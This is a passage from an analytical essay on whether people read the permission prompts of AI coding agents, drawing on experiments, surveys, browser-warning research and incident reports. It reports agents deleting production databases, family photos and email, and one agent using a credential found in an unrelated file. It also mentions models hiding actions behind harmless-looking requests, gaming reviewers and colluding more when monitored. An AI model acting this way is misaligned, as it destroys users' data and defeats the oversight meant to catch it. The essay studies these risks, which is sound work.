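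They also suggest comparing different types of alert. If doctors override every type at a similarly high rate, fatigue is a plausible explanation. If the rates differ, doctors are probably distinguishing between alerts, though they may be misjudging which ones matter. Vendors could make the same comparison with data they already have. Users who approve deletions as often as test runs may have stopped reading the prompts. If they refuse deletions far more often, they are at least noticing what the agent is asking to do.

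## Do people read the requests they approve?

The most direct published test of whether people notice a dangerous request before approving it is an experiment Anthropic reported in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

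Of the 1,053 testers, 910 approved the command and 143 (13.6 percent) refused. In a sample this size, chance alone would rarely move the refusal rate by more than about two percentage points. The automated reviewer in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. Both rejected 137 commands and both allowed 110.

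| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, a second check by a person would have added very little. The reviewer and the testers together stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for the reviewer alone. Testers also tended to miss the commands that the reviewer missed. They refused about 15 percent of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only about 5 percent of those it allowed.

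Testers also did worse as sessions went on, which fits approval fatigue. They refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's block rate stayed flat.

But fatigue during the session explains few of the approvals. If every tester had refused at the early rate of 17 percent, about 179 would have refused instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved. Five out of six testers approved a clearly dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts. They may have brought the habit of approving from similar tools, or never thought that checking commands was part of the job.

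The decline is hard to interpret because Anthropic hasn't published how many testers saw the dangerous command at each stage, or whether the timing was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through prompts fastest. Some of the decline would then reflect differences between testers rather than individual testers losing attention.

### How the test setting may have biased the result

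The testers weren't working on their own code, which probably made them more willing to approve requests. They may also have assumed that a paid study wouldn't let them destroy anything valuable. A tester who fully understood the command could have approved it for either reason, so some of the 910 approvals may not have been mistakes. Payment may also have encouraged approval, since refusing a request could delay the end of the task.

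The testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual and raised the refusal rate. The effect was probably limited because they didn't know the study was about permission prompts. Instructions can also affect the refusal rate a great deal. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, non-developers refused about 60 percent of overreaching requests, but the researcher had asked them to answer carefully and told them that their job was to make decisions.

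The planted commands may also have been easier to notice than real ones. When an agent tries to empty a database, it usually does so during a task and with some explanation of why this would help. A command that a researcher swaps in may have no connection to the work around it. If the planted commands looked out of place, both the testers and the automated reviewer would probably catch a smaller share of the dangerous actions that an agent generated itself.

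Each tester saw only one planted command, which kept them from learning to look for tricks. But one answer per person can't show whether about one in seven testers is reliably careful or every tester has about a one-in-seven chance of noticing a planted command. This matters when choosing a default because a reliably careful minority would lose protection under automated review.

The published results also omit how often the testers refused harmless requests, which readers need to interpret the 13.6 percent refusal rate for dangerous ones. If the testers refused only 3 percent of harmless requests, they were more than four times as likely to refuse a dangerous one, so at least some of them were telling the two apart, but if they refused 13.6 percent of both, they weren't.

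It isn't clear how much programming experience the testers had. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in its chart caption. People who test software for a living but rarely use a command line could easily miss what a command does, which would make their refusal rate lower than that of Claude Code's usual users.

Anthropic was studying its own product and published the result in the post that made the product a default. An outside firm ran the sessions and recorded the answers, which gives some protection against miscounting. But Anthropic hasn't published the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. Its reviewer targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If the planted commands were clear examples of those categories, the reviewer's 89 percent would overstate its general ability,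 although this wouldn't explain why people approved the commands. Anthropic could also have withheld the result if the testers had done well.

Research on browser warnings gives a rough idea of how much an artificial setting can affect people's behavior. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews laboratory studies of SSL warnings, which a browser shows when it can't confirm that its connection to a website is secure. In one study, more than 40 percent of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In another, 53 percent of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, compared with 36 percent of those using their own passwords.

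Laboratory participants heeded Firefox's SSL warnings between 20 and 45 percent of the time. Ordinary users heeded a similar Firefox warning 67 percent of the time, which made them about 1.5 to 3.3 times as likely to heed it. If the same correction applied to Anthropic's testers, developers working on their own code would refuse between about 20 and 46 percent of clearly dangerous commands. That would be much better than the testers' 13.6 percent, but developers would still approve more than half, and the reviewer would still do much better on this set of commands. The correction is only a guess, since a full-page browser warning looks very different from a routine permission prompt.

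Nobody appears to have published a detailed critique of the experiment's design. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), writing on his blog the day after the announcement, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He pointed out that the reviewer would still have let 11 percent of the commands through, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on prompt injection.

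### What developers report about their own habits

Surveys of working developers avoid the artificial setting, but they depend on people describing their own behaviour accurately. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, recruited in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They discarded 380 of 583 submissions to remove careless and fake answers. About 64 percent of the remaining respondents lived in the United States, 79 percent used Claude Code, and half used agents every day.

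The survey asked how often respondents approved each of seven types of agent action without close review. The share who answered "often" or "very often" ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or outside services. Sixty-four percent gave one of those answers for at least one type.

That total is less alarming given that a respondent could qualify on any one of seven types of action. If developers' habits for one type were unrelated to their habits for another, more than 80 percent would have qualified. The lower figure suggests that loose approval is concentrated among some developers, who do it for several types of action. More than a third of respondents don't often do it for any type. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can also be sensible, and Wu and colleagues treat it as a habit, not an error.

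People who carefully review their agents' code don't always review other actions as closely. About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. This gap could be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference.

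Developers who reviewed code by inspecting diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check. With a permission prompt, developers have to predict the effects of a command that hasn't run yet, and those effects may never appear in the code.

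Wu and colleagues found that 70 percent of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. Heavy users might hear about more incidents and also review less closely, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

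The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show whether learning about incidents makes people careless. Some respondents may know about an incident because they approved something they shouldn't have. Others may be paying attention to the agent's output instead of the prompts, since 57 percent of respondents said they watch the output and step in when needed, most often to correct a misunderstanding of the task. Still, the survey gives little support to the idea that better-informed users will read their prompts.

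Developers who gave agents more independence also tended to approve more actions without close review. Wu and colleagues compared how much independence people allowed in 11 kinds of work with how often they approved each of the seven types of action without close review. The two rose together in 48 of the 77 combinations. The people whose agents do the most may therefore be the least likely to read prompts carefully.

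The practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described themselves more favourably. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7 percent said they read them carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the agent kept asking for similar ones. Another often approved requests without much thought because of pressure to deliver.

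In the same survey, 76.6 percent said that they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 63.6 percent said the same of unexpected requests. If this is accurate, many developers check the most important requests most closely.

These answers are hard to reconcile with an experiment in which 86 percent of people approved a clearly dangerous command. Respondents may be overstating their care. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and few developers like to admit to carelessness, so the true rates of unread approvals are probably higher than reported. Or respondents may be more careful with their own projects than paid testers are with somebody else's. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 30.8 percent said they take more care at work than on personal projects, so the stakes seem to matter to some people.

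Selective attention can also fail even when people sincerely practise it. A developer who wants to scrutinise deletions first has to notice them, and someone who skims may miss one at the end of a long command. About a third of the respondents said that they check the file named in a request, and a quarter that they focus on the command or title. With those habits, they would catch an obvious deletion but not one inside a script with a harmless name. Reading a request doesn't guarantee understanding it either. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* sometimes misinterpreted the evidence from tests they had run on an agent's work.

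### Habituation to warnings, from browsers to coding agents

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. Concern about it is much older than coding agents. Wu and colleagues cite brain-imaging research that found people habituate to computer warnings and that varying a warning's appearance reduces the effect.

According to Akhawe and Felt, researchers ran the first laboratory study of SSL warnings in 2006. They asked 22 people to tell real websites from fake ones, and at the last site the browser displayed a warning. Fifteen quickly clicked through without reading it, even though they knew they were supposed to be looking for signs of danger. Only one participant could later say what the warning said. Later laboratory studies had similar results, and many security experts concluded that asking users to make security decisions was futile.

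A 2012 study of phone users seemed to confirm this. At the time, Android listed everything an app could access just before installation, and users could accept the whole list or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17 percent paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory, 42 percent didn't know that the permissions existed, and only 3 percent of the online group correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

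One in five laboratory participants could describe in detail a time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues suggested that such people could protect others by writing reviews of suspicious apps. A coding agent's permission prompt offers no such benefit, because the command usually concerns one person's project and nobody else sees the request.

People who ignore a screen may have ignored it from the first day, so low attention alone isn't evidence of habituation. Akhawe and Felt came closer to showing habituation with field data on more than 25 million warnings, which Chrome and Firefox collected from consenting users in May and June 2013. They found that attention was lower where warnings were more frequent. They also found signs that technically skilled users ignored warnings more often, which is discouraging for tools used mostly by developers.

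But the same data showed that users did not click through every warning. They continued past only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious or fraudulent websites and about a quarter of Chrome's malware warnings. They continued past 33 percent of Firefox's SSL warnings and 70.2 percent of Chrome's. A fifth of the Firefox users who went ahead first unticked a default setting, so they had at least looked at the dialog.

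Users may have ignored SSL warnings more often than malware and fraud warnings partly because they had learned that SSL warnings often didn't matter. Nearly all the malware and fraud warnings were correct, while many SSL warnings came from badly configured websites. If so, permission prompts have the same problem as SSL warnings, because most precede harmless commands and users learn from each routine approval that nothing bad happens when they say yes.

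The wide gap between click-through rates for Chrome's and Firefox's SSL warnings suggested that design mattered too. Firefox required three clicks to continue and by default remembered the user's decision, while Chrome required one click and showed the warning again on every visit. Google's researchers therefore tried to write a better warning. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) described a version with short, plain text and no technical terms. The safe choice was a bright blue button, and the option to continue was a grey link behind the word "Advanced".

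After Chrome adopted the new design, the share of SSL warnings that users heeded rose from 37 to 62 percent. In more than 7,500 short survey responses, the new text conveyed the source of the threat slightly better, but comprehension stayed low for every warning the researchers tested. They attributed the higher rate to what they call opinionated design, which uses visual cues to steer people towards the recommended choice even if they don't read the text.

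So people can behave more safely without understanding a request any better. That works for an SSL warning because browser makers want users to turn back every time. It is less useful for an ordinary permission prompt, since an agent would get nothing done if its users refused most requests. The software would have to recognise a command as dangerous before it could steer users towards refusing it.

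Recent work on code review suggests that people may also habituate to agents. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents on public projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Reviewers approved 30.1 percent of the time in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8 percent in the later half. Across ten groups of reviews ordered by the reviewer's experience, approval rose by 14.5 percentage points from the first group to the last, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent.

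Approvals could also have risen because the agents' code improved and reviewers came to trust it, and the four main agents in the data all received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation. Approval followed each reviewer's experience much more closely than the calendar date, and the pull requests didn't become smaller. Reviewers whose approval rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments. Reviewers on the same projects became less likely to approve code written by humans, so they weren't simply growing more lenient.

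However, the median wait before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which doesn't look like reflexive approval. Yu and colleagues think the pull requests spent longer in a queue and reviewers then spent less time on each one, but they couldn't observe either directly. They also had no measure of code quality, and if the agents' work improved, approving more of it with fewer comments would be reasonable. The setting also differs from permission prompts, because these reviewers still withheld approval in most of their reviews.

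## What do the few refusals accomplish?

Users refuse about 3 percent of permission prompts in both Claude Code and Kiro, for several reasons. Some refusals stop a dangerous action, such as emptying the team's database. Others redirect the agent, as when a developer who wants a bug fixed refuses an edit that only rewrites the test so that it passes. Users can also refuse something harmless but unwanted, such as a commit when they prefer to write the commit message themselves.

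No vendor appears to have published how refusals divide among these purposes, although the safety value of prompts depends heavily on that split. If every refusal stopped a dangerous action, prompts would prevent 30 such actions per 1,000 requests. If only one refusal in 100 did, they would prevent about one per 3,300 requests. Corrections save time, but they can often wait until after the action because a developer can undo a bad edit, whereas a permanent deletion has to be refused before it happens.

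Vendors would struggle to separate refusals that prevent harm from those that only decline something unwanted, even if they tried. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, an agent wrote a command that would share a script for debugging by posting it to GitHub's Gist service. The command looks the same whether the script is confidential, in which case refusing prevents a leak, or a toy example, in which case the user is only declining something they don't want.

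Researchers who study coding sessions usually classify users' objections by form rather than by what they prevented. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded sessions, separates correcting, rejecting, interrupting and redirecting the agent. It puts a refused tool call in the same category as reverting finished work. In an example from *SWE-chat*, a user asked for a change to a README file, but the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. The interruption may have protected the user's machine or only saved a few minutes.

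People also tend not to explain their refusals. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear reviewer feedback on 67.9 percent of a sample of rejected pull requests, even though reviewers have a comment box and plenty of time. Someone refusing a single command has even less reason to write an explanation.

### Why developers step in

The closest available evidence is a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, in which the most common reasons for intervening concerned the quality and direction of the agent's work.

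| Reason for intervening | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than requested | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it should not touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

These figures count developers, so they don't show how often each reason arises. Suppose that, out of 100 developers, 65 each correct a misunderstanding ten times a month and 34 each stop one risky command a month. Only 34 of the 684 interventions, about 5 percent, would concern danger, even though a third of developers had stopped something risky. The categories also overlap, since an agent may run a destructive command that changes more than the developer requested.

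Interventions are only a proxy for refused prompts. They include messages typed while the agent works and runs stopped halfway, and many happen when no prompt is on the screen. For example, a developer may notice a misunderstanding only once the code is finished. Prompts appear before commands and edits, so risky commands could make up a larger share of refusals than of interventions in general. Developers may also remember the one time they stopped a deletion better than the many times they corrected a misunderstanding.

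For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude analyse 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code and group the reasons. Users were supplying missing technical context or a correction in 32 percent of cases, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent. Users had received enough help in 7 percent, wanted to take the next step themselves, such as committing the code, in another 7 percent, and changed the requirements in 5 percent.

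None of these groups is specifically for stopping dangerous actions. However, together they cover only about two-thirds of interruptions, and the corrections group could include users who stopped a deletion. Interruptions also don't include cases where users wait for a prompt and refuse.

Both sources suggest that most refusals correct the agent and a small minority stop a dangerous action. A developer who answers 50 prompts a day and refuses 3 percent of them makes three refusals every two days. If 5 percent of those refusals stopped a dangerous action, the developer would stop one about every 13 working days. At 1 percent, it would be one about every 67 working days. Both percentages are assumptions, but the resulting rates are far below the maximum of three every two days, which would require every refusal to stop a dangerous action.

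### Refusals that stopped real danger

At least some refusals stop dangerous actions. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on 52 real cases of overreach. Some came from sessions in which an employee denied the action, while others were discovered only afterwards. Anthropic says the set is small because each case requires Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it.

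These cases can't show how often prompts work, because Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 52 an employee denied, or how many prompts its employees answered while it was collecting the cases. The set also can't measure how well employees detect danger, because it leaves out any dangerous action that an employee approved and nobody noticed later. And Anthropic's employees probably know the weaknesses of Claude Code better than most customers do.

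A person might catch things that a model would miss, partly because the person knows what they meant. In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Likewise, the user whose vague request led an agent to delete remote branches may have meant only local copies. In both cases, a prompt that named the target would have let the user check it against what they meant.

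### Three incidents

Public incident reports make prompts look worse, partly because a prompt that works leaves no damage to report. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of its 290 reports. Most of these involved automatic approval, but in 31, a prompt did not give the user enough information to decide.

Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday computer work, to organise his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked permission to delete what it identified as temporary Microsoft Office files, and Davidov agreed. It then deleted 15 years of family photos. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* quotes the agent's explanation that its script had run a deletion command on a folder it had wrongly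 identified as empty. Davidov recovered the photos through an iCloud backup after calling Apple.

Davidov's answer was sensible given the description in the request. Reading it more carefully wouldn't have helped much, because it contained no mention of photos. To protect him, a prompt would have had to list the files the command would delete.

In Alexey Grigorev's case, a prompt could have helped at one point but probably not at another. Grigorev teaches Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" recording what it manages. In February 2026, he was running Claude Code in bypass mode on a new laptop that didn't have this file. As he told Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, the agent planned to create about a hundred resources when he expected five or six, and it started before he had taken in the number. He stopped it, but the unwanted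 resources it had already created needed cleaning up. A prompt before it started creating them would have given him time to refuse.

During the cleanup, Grigorev copied over the old state file, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder without his noticing. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything the state file covers. Grigorev (2026) wrote in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that this "looked logical", so he did not stop it. The command deleted his course platform's production database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and the database's automatic backups. Amazon restored the data about 24 hours later from a copy that Grigorev couldn't see.

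No permission prompt appeared before the deletion, but Grigorev had already read and accepted the proposal. He knew what the command did and was wrong only about which resources it would affect. He would probably have approved a prompt that showed only the command. A list of the resources it would delete might have changed his mind, since the course database would have been on the list.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane, 2026), an account by the founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, describes a deletion that nobody had a chance to refuse. An agent in the code editor Cursor ran into a login problem while working on a test system. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's production database at Railway, its cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's interface did not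 ask for confirmation.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request carried a valid token, so the interface treated it like any other authorised command. Railway later recovered the data and now delays such deletions by 48 hours so that customers can undo them.

A permission prompt might have prevented this loss. The command contained the word `volumeDelete`, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. The user couldn't have told from the volume's ID that it held production data, but they could have refused without knowing that. They would still have had to notice the word, and in Anthropic's experiment most testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

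### Watching instead of approving

Users can also supervise an agent by letting it run and interrupting when something looks wrong. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions with full automatic approval rose from about 20 percent among new users to more than 40 percent by the time users had completed 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted more. People with around ten sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, compared with around 9 percent for more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

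Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. It thinks effective oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters, and doesn't require approving every action. It warns that rules requiring such approval would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. If this is right, a user who approves everything may still be supervising the agent in another way.

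The Decoder played down the same figures, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled, but about 91 percent of turns still ran uninterrupted. Counting by turn could also exaggerate the increase. If a new user's turn contains ten tool calls on average, interrupting 5 percent of turns means one interruption per 200 calls. If an experienced user's turn contains 20, interrupting 9 percent means one per 222 calls, so the experienced user would interrupt slightly less often per call.

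Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more of their input, and Claude Code at the time started new users with manual approval. Software is also unusually easy to supervise because people can test the result before releasing it. More experience with agents doesn't always lead to more intervention. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

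A higher interruption rate also doesn't show that monitoring catches dangerous actions, since the most common reasons for interrupting were corrections and delays. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers may be shifting their attention from approval to monitoring, but leave this for future studies to test. In the same survey, only 20 percent of developers said they log or audit what their agents do.

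Someone watching an agent may also interrupt it too late. Grigorev was watching when the agent began creating resources but didn't stop it before it had created some. At PocketOS, even an attentive observer would have had only seconds to understand the single request that deleted the data, and stopping the agent afterward wouldn't have brought the data back.

Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, then watched it speedily delete her email, according to a post that Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. The messages she sent from her phone didn't stop it, so she had to run to the computer. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, she had come to trust the agent after testing it on a small inbox. She suspects that the larger inbox triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long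 session to save space, and that her instruction got lost.

An instruction to ask first is weaker than a permission prompt because it works only if the model retains and follows it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 28 of its 290 reports partly to instructions that had dropped out of the agent's memory. A program that pauses before every deletion would still pause after the instruction was lost.

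In a sample of almost one million tool calls that customers made through Anthropic's developer interface, only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these judgements, and the calls came from many products besides coding agents. If irreversible calls were spread evenly at that rate, a session of 100 calls would have about a 55 percent chance of containing at least one. Users would presumably want most of these actions, but watching the agent can't prevent an unwanted one unless the user reacts before the agent acts.

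Even reversible actions need someone to notice the problem in time. Among the file reports where the user's awareness was known, 83 percent of users noticed the harm immediately, which is a reason to watch the agent. But in 40 percent of the reports with a known outcome, some or all of the harm could not be undone. That figure is much higher than 0.8 percent because it covers only cases where something had already gone wrong, often without a backup.

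### Authorisation and blame

Approving a prompt also authorises the agent to act, even if the user catches no problems. Anthropic instructs its automated reviewer to treat anything an agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Consent matters most when an action affects other people or can't be undone, such as sending a message in the user's name. Cowork has an automatic approval mode, but according to Anthropic's help page, the agent still needs an explicit "Allow" from the user before it permanently deletes files.

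A developer who clicks yes without reading may make later checks less reliable. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its reviewer had missed, it found that the reviewer usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In some cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that as permission for the new one.

Prompts also show users what the agent is doing. A developer who sees a request to connect to a production server learns that the agent has access to it, even if they allow the connection. They might then remove that access before the next task. A log could provide the same information without interrupting anyone, but few developers seem to keep or read one, and those who do would see the entry only after the agent had acted.

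Approval can also shift blame to the person who gave it. Grigorev says the incident was his fault because he delegated decisions he should have made himself. He had good reason to take responsibility, since he understood the tool, had overruled the agent's advice to keep the two projects separate, and had chosen to run it without prompts. But he also told Rootly that the real problem was a process that let the agent reach production at all.

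It is harder to blame someone for approving a request they didn't understand. Davidov consented to deleting temporary files, not photos. Many developers know they are accepting responsibility for things they haven't understood. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Forty-six percent worried about being held responsible for code that they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs. These answers concern finished code, but someone approving a command whose effects are hidden is in a similar position.

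Permission prompts can help a company defend itself when its agent causes damage. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business suffered an outage after engineers let its Kiro agent make changes to a system and the agent reportedly decided to delete and recreate it. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon called this "user error, not AI error", saying that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the employee involved had broader permissions than expected. If the permissions were wrong, that was a human mistake, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose to delete a working system.

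Vendors have a commercial interest in letting agents work without stopping, but prompts help them avoid blame even if nobody reads them. When a user approves a harmful command, the vendor can point to the user's decision. If the vendor's automated reviewer allows the same command, the vendor can still say that the user chose automated review, but its own model approved the command.

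## Do prompts deter risky requests?

A permission prompt can prevent harm even if no request is refused. Requesters who expect a review may never make their worst requests, in which case the approval rate rises because the prompt works.

Suppose users refuse half of all dangerous requests and 2 percent of harmless ones. If 1 percent of requests are dangerous, users approve 97.5 percent overall. If the prospect of review cuts that share to 0.1 percent, they approve 98.0 percent.

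| Per 10,000 requests | Dangerous | Refused by users | Approved by users | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deterrence | 100 | 50 | 50 | 97.5% |
| Strong deterrence | 10 | 5 | 5 | 98.0% |

With deterrence, dangerous actions fall from 50 to 5. If a vendor then removed the prompts and the dangerous share returned to 1 percent, all 100 dangerous requests would go ahead, 95 more than with the prompts. A vendor that looked only at refusals might expect just five more, because it would have seen only five dangerous requests stopped.

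A rising approval rate isn't evidence of deterrence, because the same increase would occur if users refused 1.6 percent of harmless requests instead of 2 percent and dangerous requests stayed the same. This tenfold drop in dangerous requests also adds less than half a percentage point to the approval rate, so deterrence on this scale can't explain why Claude Code's rate rose by four points.

Whether prompts deter anyone depends on who is making the request. The agent proposes it, but the maker of a tool or extension decides what access it needs, and the user words the task.

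### Would an agent hold back?

A permission prompt deters an agent only if the agent expects a review and therefore proposes an action that is safer, not just one that looks safer.

According to *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, a copy of Claude Code's instructions on a personal blog, the model is told that the user may approve or deny a tool call. After a refusal, it is supposed to consider the user's reasons and not repeat the same call. But other instructions may weaken the model's expectation that the user will review its calls. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco describes a passage that tells the agent to stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope, and suggests that the user isn't available to answer questions. Milco found this passage active on a computer where manual approval was the default.

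Of the four causes of dangerous actions that Anthropic lists, overeagerness seems the easiest to deter, because an agent that knows it is stretching its instructions could ask first. Deterrence can't prevent an honest mistake. The agent that deleted Nick Davidov's family photos had identified the folder as empty, so it had no reason to hold back. In a prompt injection, the attacker may care about the permission prompt even if the agent doesn't, and may choose a less conspicuous command. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model with a goal of its own could hide what it is doing by submitting a request that looks harmless, or by acting inside the sandbox, where OpenAI's reviewer doesn't check.

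Agents reportedly face pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle, which is a reason to expect little restraint from ordinary agents too. This argument is based on incentives, not measurement, but OpenAI does monitor Codex for attempts to game the reviewer and stops it after repeated refusals. More often, Codex changes course, and in OpenAI's internal use it found an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals. That doesn't show deterrence, which would require Codex to choose the acceptable solution before any refusal.

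The closest thing to evidence that agents behave differently when approval is required is a test of overreach, *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents 500 ordinary tasks with opportunities to do more than the user had asked. In one, the user wants a folder tidied, and the folder contains the only copy of some production credentials. The researchers ran the same three models in four products. The models overreached in 0.2 to 4.5 percent of runs in OpenHands, an open-source agent that asks before continuing, and in 5.4 to 27.7 percent in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 1.1 percent of runs in OpenHands and 27.7 percent in Claude Code. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the other products, so its agents weren't simply doing less.

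Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to how each product controls permissions, but the products also differ in other ways. The paper describes the benchmark as testing agents with the permission gate disabled, so it isn't clear that the agents in OpenHands expected anyone to review their actions. The benchmark also counts only actions that agents carried out, so an agent that proposed deleting the credentials and then waited for an answer would have looked cautious, even though nothing had deterred it from proposing the deletion. OpenHands did worse on clean-up tasks in a repeat run, where its agents overreached in 20 percent of tasks, compared with 8 percent for Claude Code, though the benchmark has only 25 such tasks.

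Other researchers have told models that someone is watching, with mixed results. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports that models change how they communicate when told about an observer. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested agents that make market decisions. Warning them about monitoring generally reduced collusion slightly, but in one condition agents colluded significantly more after learning that their thoughts would be monitored. Neither study involved permission prompts, which let a person stop an action as well as observe it.

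### Toolmakers and the example of Windows Vista

The maker of a tool that agents use, such as a connector to a company's database, could respond to prompts by asking for less access. The maker would do this only if it knew that the tool causes prompts, lost something because of them, and found redesigning the tool easier than getting around the prompts. There appears to be no public data on this for agents' tools, but Microsoft has published some for Windows programs.

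Windows Vista introduced User Account Control, which shows a prompt when a program needs administrator rights to change the system. In *User Account Control*, Microsoft vice president Ben Fathi reports that consumers with administrator accounts approved 89 percent of these prompts in Vista and 91 percent after its first major update. In one laboratory study, only 13 percent of participants could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared, and some didn't remember seeing one.

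Meanwhile, the number of different programs and tasks causing prompts fell 78 percent, from 775,312 in Vista's first months to 168,149 by August 2008. The share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50 to 33 percent. Fathi credits the drop to software makers, many of whose programs had requested administrator rights they didn't need.

Some of the decline probably had other causes. Fathi acknowledges that people install less software and change fewer settings once a computer is no longer new. Microsoft had also removed some of Windows' own prompts. Even so, the number of Windows components among the 50 most frequent sources of prompts rose from 17 to 29. Fathi attributes this increase to other companies' work on their programs, but fewer installations of new software could also have caused it.

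Users approved about nine in ten prompts and often didn't understand them. If Fathi is right, the prompts still changed software, because they annoyed users and so gave software makers a reason to stop causing them. An approval rate doesn't measure this effect, because a program that no longer needs administrator rights produces no prompt to count.

But most of the requests that disappeared were probably unnecessary rather than dangerous. Jon DeVaan, a Microsoft executive, wrote in *Update on UAC* (2009) that clever malware avoids operations that cause a prompt. Mark Russinovich adds in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* that malware can steal or delete all of a user's data without administrator rights. A malicious toolmaker might likewise do damage through actions that don't trigger a coding agent's prompts.

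Microsoft reduced the number of prompts in Windows 7 because it feared that users were answering out of habit and missing the critical ones. About 40 percent of the prompts came from Windows itself. Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, argued that these didn't encourage Microsoft to improve its own code and only made people click through a dialog that most of them didn't read. The default setting in Windows 7 therefore kept prompts for other companies' programs and dropped most of those for Windows' own. Computerworld reported that Microsoft expected users to see 29 percent fewer prompts. Microsoft also tested clearer dialogs, and 83 percent of participants could say why the dialog they saw had appeared.

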